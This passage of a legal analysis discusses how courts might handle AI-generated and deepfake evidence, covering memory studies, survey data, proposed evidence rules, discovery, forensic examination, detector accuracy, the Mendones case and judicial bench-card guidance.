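In a 2010 study by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, 60 students did a computerised gambling task. Nobody cheated, but the researchers later showed some of the students a video doctored to make it look as if another participant had. Nearly half of those who watched it were willing to testify that they had personally seen the cheating, compared with one in ten of those who were only told about it.

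In a 2009 study, Robert Nash and Wade falsely accused participants of taking money during a similar task. They showed some participants a doctored video of the theft and told the others that such a video existed. Everyone confessed, and most came to believe they had taken the money. Because both groups confessed, the confessions are not evidence that watching a fake video does more damage than hearing about one.

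In both experiments, researchers put people in the position of witnesses or suspects and tried to distort their memories of an event. Jurors did not witness the event in dispute, so they have no memories of it to distort. They would also hear an expert explain why the recording might be fake, and a judge tell them what to do if they agreed with the expert.

More relevant research, on the "continued influence effect", finds that misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, so it is reasonable to expect that an instruction to disregard a fake will work imperfectly. A direct test would compare the verdicts of mock jurors who heard a disputed voicemail, the expert's evidence and the judge's instruction with the verdicts of mock jurors who never heard the voicemail. Grossman and Grimm cite no such experiment, and their statement that the effect on jurors is often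 "permanent and indelible" goes further than their evidence.

### How often does this happen?

The Committee is waiting mainly because courts have seen few deepfake disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges, including magistrate and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (about 1.6 per cent) said they had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

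These figures are good evidence that deepfake challenges are still rare in federal court. They are weaker evidence of how common deepfakes are, because judges can report only the exhibits that somebody challenged, and a successful fake goes unnoticed. The response rate was 45 per cent, and the survey excluded state courts, which hear most family disputes. In those disputes, a forger may need only a phone and a recording of a former partner. In a British custody case in 2020, a mother used software and online tutorials to fake a recording of the father making threats, and his lawyers exposed it by examining the metadata.

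In a survey response, one judge described a case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's indictment in a Texas federal court (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. No court had ruled on whether the material was authentic, so a count of authenticity rulings would miss the case. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so the case is better evidence of how far fabricated material can get in a prosecution than of how common deepfakes are.

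The Committee wants to keep its draft in reserve so that it can act "without delay" if the problem grows. That is optimistic, because the draft would still have to go through public comment and every later stage of approval. Fifteen challenges do not amount to an emergency, but the Committee could publish the draft without committing to adopt it.

### The Boston meeting

The Committee also wanted advice for the Boston meeting on 15 October 2026 on whether its Rule 901(c) should cover all AI or only generative AI, and on whether courts needed the rule now, later or not at all.

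IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both warned about the challenge deepfakes pose to courts. According to 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), an article from the Epoch Times in Taiwan, OpenAI told the judiciary on the day of the meeting that even further progress might not produce a scientific method of identifying deepfakes. In May, Shapiro had urged the Committee to wait and see how the contest between generators and detectors developed. OpenAI's warning weakens that argument, since waiting may not bring a reliable detector.

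The meeting apparently ended without a decision to go ahead. A day later, IBTimes UK still described judges as considering the changes. Law360 has reported that officials are close to shelving the AI project. Even if the Committee revives its draft, Rule 901(c), like Rule 707, could not take effect before December 2029.

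## Preparing the dispute before trial: deadlines, discovery and forensic experts

Since no new rule is close, Grossman and Grimm want judges to start managing AI evidence early in a case. Grossman and Grimm think these disputes are too complex and time-consuming to resolve during a trial or on the eve of one. Their advice amounts to a timetable:

1. In the scheduling order, which sets the calendar for the case, the judge gives the parties a date for disclosing any AI-generated evidence they plan to use.
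2. The judge sets a deadline for challenging that evidence.
3. The parties carry out discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other.
4. Any experts submit their reports.
5. The parties file written motions explaining in detail why the judge should admit or exclude the evidence.
6. The judge holds a hearing and rules well before trial.

The judge should also tell the lawyers and experts in advance what the hearing has to cover. For acknowledged AI evidence, that means validity, reliability, error rates and bias. For an alleged deepfake, it means the exhibit's most likely source, any signs of manipulation in its content or metadata, and the balance between its probative value and potential prejudice.

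The first step has a gap, because no one is likely to disclose an alleged deepfake as AI-generated. A party that has sharpened a video with AI can say so, but a forger will not, and a party with a genuine recording has no AI use to disclose. If the deadline for challenges covers only evidence disclosed as AI-generated, it will not apply to alleged deepfakes. A judge could avoid this by requiring early disclosure of all important recordings, images and messages, however the parties say they were made.

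### An election lawsuit in 2028

*Deepfakes in Court* (Dalal, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes close to that solution. Its eight authors include Grossman, Grimm and John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota. They apply an earlier version of the timetable to an imaginary lawsuit in August 2028, three months before a presidential election.

A candidate called Connie sues her opponent, Eric, and a social media company that works for him. A network of 6,000 automated accounts has spread videos of her in compromising poses with a Chinese embassy official, and audio in which she seems to ask for money. Connie says the videos and audio are fake. Eric says the same about a recording she has of the company's chief executive telling him, "We buried her."

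The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already provide occasions for raising these disputes. Rule 26(f) requires the parties to meet to plan discovery at least 21 days before the scheduling conference. Within 14 days of that meeting, they must describe or hand over the electronic material that supports their case, whether or not AI made it. At a conference under Rule 16, the judge can then ask each side whether it plans to challenge any of the other side's recordings as fake.

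Both sides would use discovery to look for corroboration. Connie could compare a video's metadata with evidence of where she was at the time, and could demand phone records to show that Eric and the chief executive spoke when her recording suggests they did. Such evidence may settle more than examining the recordings would. If hospital records showed that Eric was in surgery at the time, he would have a strong argument for excluding the audio. If he merely denied that the voice was his, and the recording was central to the case, he would almost certainly fail to have it excluded.

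Connie also must put the videos of herself into evidence, because she cannot prove they defamed her without showing what they contain. She is therefore both offering the videos and calling them deepfakes, which Grossman and Grimm's definition of unacknowledged AI evidence does not allow for.

The example is less helpful on speed. Dalal and colleagues note that judges can adjust the dates, but the article does not set out a shortened timetable, and Eric gains from every week of delay. Despite the article's national-security theme, the scenario also leaves out classified evidence, which could make it much harder to give the other side a file's full history.

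### What each side must hand over

The opponent of acknowledged AI evidence needs to know how the developer built, trained and tested the system. Grossman and Grimm would allow discovery of the training data, the validation studies and who did them, the rates of false positives and false negatives, and any known biases. Discovery might extend to the source code.

None of that helps with an alleged deepfake. The opponent may need the original phone or other device, and the native file (the file in the format in which the device first saved it) with its metadata. A screenshot or forwarded copy may lack most of this information.

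Both kinds of discovery will provoke objections. Most parties that use AI license it from a developer, who may regard the training data and code as trade secrets. The owner of a phone may not want a stranger looking through it. Grossman and Grimm propose a protective order, in which the judge limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. A party that still refuses to disclose cannot use the evidence, because relying on an exhibit while preventing the other side from testing it would be unfair and perhaps violate due process.

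This works well for commercial software. A police force or company that knows it may lose evidence has a reason to buy from developers who will let their systems be examined. It is harsher on a person whose only proof of a threat is a voicemail, since she had no such choice. The man she accuses could also call the message fake to get access to her phone. A judge could reduce that risk by ordering discovery in stages, starting with the native file and its metadata and moving to the phone only if they leave real doubt about whether the message is authentic. An independent examiner could also extract the relevant material without giving the man everything else on the phone.

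### What a forensic examiner looks for

Grossman and Grimm consider experts "almost unavoidable" for both acknowledged and unacknowledged AI-generated evidence. They say the party offering the evidence will need one to authenticate it and the opponent will need one to challenge it. The claim about authentication overstates present law, which lets a witness who recognises a voice authenticate a recording. But an opponent who says the voice is a clone will have trouble proving it without an expert.

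The expert's knowledge must cover the questions in dispute. A police officer, for example, may be well trained in using a facial recognition program but unable to explain how its developer trained and tested it.

An examiner can check an alleged deepfake for inconsistencies. In a video, the reflections in a person's eyes may not match, the lines of a floor may recede at the wrong angle, or the lips may not fit the sounds. In audio, the examiner listens for odd breathing, mispronunciations and strange background noise. These signs change quickly, and Grossman and Grimm warn that six-month-old advice on spotting fakes may already be out of date.

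The examiner can also investigate provenance, meaning where the file came from and what has happened to it since. Timestamps, location data and other metadata may contradict a witness's account. In an article published by EDRM, Michael Berman describes Rossbach v. Montefiore, a 2021 case in which the plaintiff produced an image of a harassing text message that she said had appeared on her iPhone 5. A defence expert showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed one of the emojis in the message.

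Some companies embed watermarks, visible or hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. People can remove watermarks from fakes or add them to genuine files, and older recordings have none.

The Canadian Judicial Council, in guidance that Lee describes, points out that logs and metadata may show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its content was real to begin with. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, the phone will produce an unaltered file with accurate metadata. Similarly, Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, report a California judge's worry that someone could file a forged vehicle title with a county clerk and obtain a certified copy of it.

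For these reasons an examiner can usually offer only an opinion, with some degree of confidence, that a file looks consistent or inconsistent with a genuine one. Dalal and colleagues add that each side will choose an expert who supports its case, so the judge will have to decide between paid advocates on a technical subject. They suggest that judges demand the experts' materials well before the hearing and consider a "science day" for experts to explain the technology more informally.

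### How well people and software detect fakes

Much of the research that Grossman and Grimm rely on dates from 2023 and 2024, so it covers older fakes and detectors. Joel Frank and colleagues tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. On average, participants correctly classified fewer than half of the images and no more than 60 per cent of the audio or text. In a 2023 study of cloned speech, people classified about 70 per cent of single clips correctly, but hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved their accuracy by less than four percentage points.

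Software had a different weakness. OpenAI's image detector recognised 98 per cent of images from the company's own generator but only 5 to 10 per cent of those from competitors. A court usually does not know which generator a forger used, so the second figure is more relevant. Dalal and colleagues tested four well-known detectors on 100 real videos, 100 deepfakes from the internet and 100 they made themselves. The detectors wrongly flagged 0 to 15 per cent of the real videos but missed 71 to 99 per cent of the fakes, many of which a person would easily have spotted.

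More recent assessments are not much more encouraging. Heaton and colleagues describe detectors that do well on clean test data but far worse on real-world fakes. The Canadian Judicial Council concluded in October 2026 that commercial detectors are useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether something is real. It wants any party that relies on one to have an expert explain its method and error rates.

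Even a much better detector could mislead a court. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine exhibits. It would flag 9 of the fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine exhibits, so only about 8 per cent of the 108 flagged exhibits would be fake. A judge who excluded all 108 would keep out 11 genuine exhibits for every fake.

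The same detector is far more useful if the parties have already found reasons for suspicion. If half of the 1,000 exhibits were fake, it would flag 450 fakes and 50 genuine items, so a flag would be right nine times in ten. A judge therefore needs to know what discovery has turned up before deciding how much weight to give a detector's result. If the detector caught only 10 per cent of fakes and also flagged 10 per cent of genuine items, a flag would be useless in either case.

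Judges cannot rely on their own eyes and ears to identify AI-generated evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, who asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training made no difference. They performed at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text, and they were most confident about the type of material they classified least accurately.

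That is awkward for any rule that moves the decision from the jury to the judge, including both versions of Rule 901(c), because a judge who only watches the video in chambers is no more likely to be right than the jurors would have been. But the judge can question witnesses, order someone to produce the phone, and postpone a ruling until an expert has reported. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recommend a similar approach, in which the proponent would have to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence once the opponent gives a specific reason for suspecting AI. Courts would routinely consider provenance, chain of custody (the record of who has held the file), technical screening and expert help.

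The study also bears on what judges should tell jurors. Grossman has warned about jurors who believe a convincing fake and jurors who become so cynical that they believe nothing. The participants made both mistakes, accepting synthetic images and audio too readily and dismissing too much genuine video and text. A general warning to distrust recordings might correct the first mistake but make the second worse. Judges would be safer directing jurors to the evidence about the particular exhibit.

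### How the judge found the fakes in Mendones

In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, the California case dismissed over deepfake videos of a witness, the judge noticed the fakes by watching them. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for judgment without a trial in March 2025 and attached the videos to their motion. Judge Victoria Kolakowski saw that the witness's face barely moved and that the footage seemed to loop. She also had a recording of the same woman that appeared genuine, in which the accent, gestures and pauses were quite different.

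In response to the judge's questions at a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits under oath. They said that two screenshots came from Instagram and Zoom, but both showed what looked like the same messaging platform. In another exhibit, supposedly from a doorbell camera, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background.

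The judge's reasoning about the metadata, which Berman quotes, is much less convincing than the comparison with the genuine video. Mendones admitted that the videos involved AI but blamed the witness for supplying hers. The judge did not believe Mendones, partly because the metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus, which cannot run Apple's own AI features. But other companies make plenty of AI video software, and a forger can make a video on one device and move it to another. The judge also suspected that someone had edited the metadata, which would make it poor evidence of which phone had recorded anything.

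According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September. The judge dismissed the case permanently, reasoning that excluding only the proven fakes would not be enough because the court or the opposing party might miss others. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution.

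Mendones supports Grossman and Grimm's advice to investigate before trial, since questioning under oath exposed weaknesses that the videos alone did not. But the case is a poor guide to how judges will cope with better fakes. Heaton and colleagues call the video "incredibly primitive" by present standards and present a more convincing version made with a popular consumer AI model.

### Who pays for the expert?

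The main objection to all this is the time and money it would take. If every disputed voicemail needed a forensic examination, courts would slow down badly and the party with less money would often lose. Grossman and Grimm admit that parties may be unable to get experts in many state cases, low-value disputes and criminal cases.

Grossman and Grimm suggest that the court appoint its own expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which they miscite as a rule of civil procedure. One neutral expert could cost less than two partisan ones, and would help a judge who cannot tell which side's expert is right. But in most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets, so the rule helps if one side can afford the fee but does little if neither can. In a criminal case, public funds can cover the expert if the law provides them. Dalal and colleagues, who include Grossman and Grimm, describe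 the cost of a court-appointed expert as "typically prohibitive".

Grossman and Grimm also suggest volunteer experts and a pool of money in each local court district. Volunteers might manage a few hours on an occasional case, but not a steady flow of family disputes. A pool is more promising because it could pay for short preliminary examinations, followed by full ones only where serious doubt remained. Grossman and Grimm do not say who would fund it.

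Free software may help a little. According to the magazine Canadian Lawyer, Grossman is co-directing a project to build an open-source framework that would help people, from family judges to litigants without lawyers, assess whether images, recordings and documents have been manipulated. They could use it to decide which exhibits to examine first, though its results would raise the same questions about error rates as any other detector's.

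Asking questions is the cheapest way to start examining a disputed exhibit. According to Runyon (2025), in *Deepfakes on trial*, Grossman suggests that judges ask whether the exhibit seems suspiciously perfect, whether the original file or device has gone missing, and whether the party's account of its loss is convoluted or hard to believe. A "yes" doesn't prove the exhibit is fake, since an honest person can lose a phone, but it is a sensible reason to spend scarce money on that exhibit rather than another.

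### Bench cards and the Canadian guidelines

Courts have begun to turn this advice into checklists. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards, short guides for judges to use while hearing a case. One covers acknowledged AI evidence and the other covers unacknowledged AI evidence. The cards list questions about an exhibit's source, chain of custody and metadata. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* adds that a neutral expert may be essential in difficult cases.

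The distinction between acknowledged and unacknowledged AI-generated evidence comes from Grossman and Grimm. NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* defines the unacknowledged category as evidence that another party challenges on grounds suggesting AI, so it includes genuine recordings. Runyon, writing for the Thomson Reuters Institute, and Furman define it more narrowly, as only material that is AI-generated.

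The bench cards are for evidence that has reached a judge, but fabricated evidence can do harm before then. Heaton and colleagues describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. The NCSC has separate guidance on digital evidence in warrant applications. A few questions about the messages' source at that stage might prevent such an arrest.

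The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federal judiciary, released its guidelines on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that they contain checklists for three kinds of AI evidence. The Council uses "acknowledged" in much the same sense as Grossman and Grimm. Unacknowledged evidence is AI-made or altered material that someone presents as authentic. The Council discusses false claims that real evidence is fake as a separate risk. The guidelines do not bind judges, but they encourage parties to disclose early and preserve native files where a dispute over authenticity is likely.

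They also suggest that judges listen for careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person" when a witness presents a recording. A witness who says this can establish who had the file but cannot vouch for what it shows.

The Council's third category, indirect AI evidence, covers documents such as affidavits and witness statements prepared with AI's help. The judge should ask whether the person who signed the document reviewed it, and whether they can separate what they know from what the software wrote. Grossman and Grimm have no separate category for such documents, but it is useful to have one because neither the software's error rate nor the file's metadata can establish whether a witness remembers what the affidavit says.
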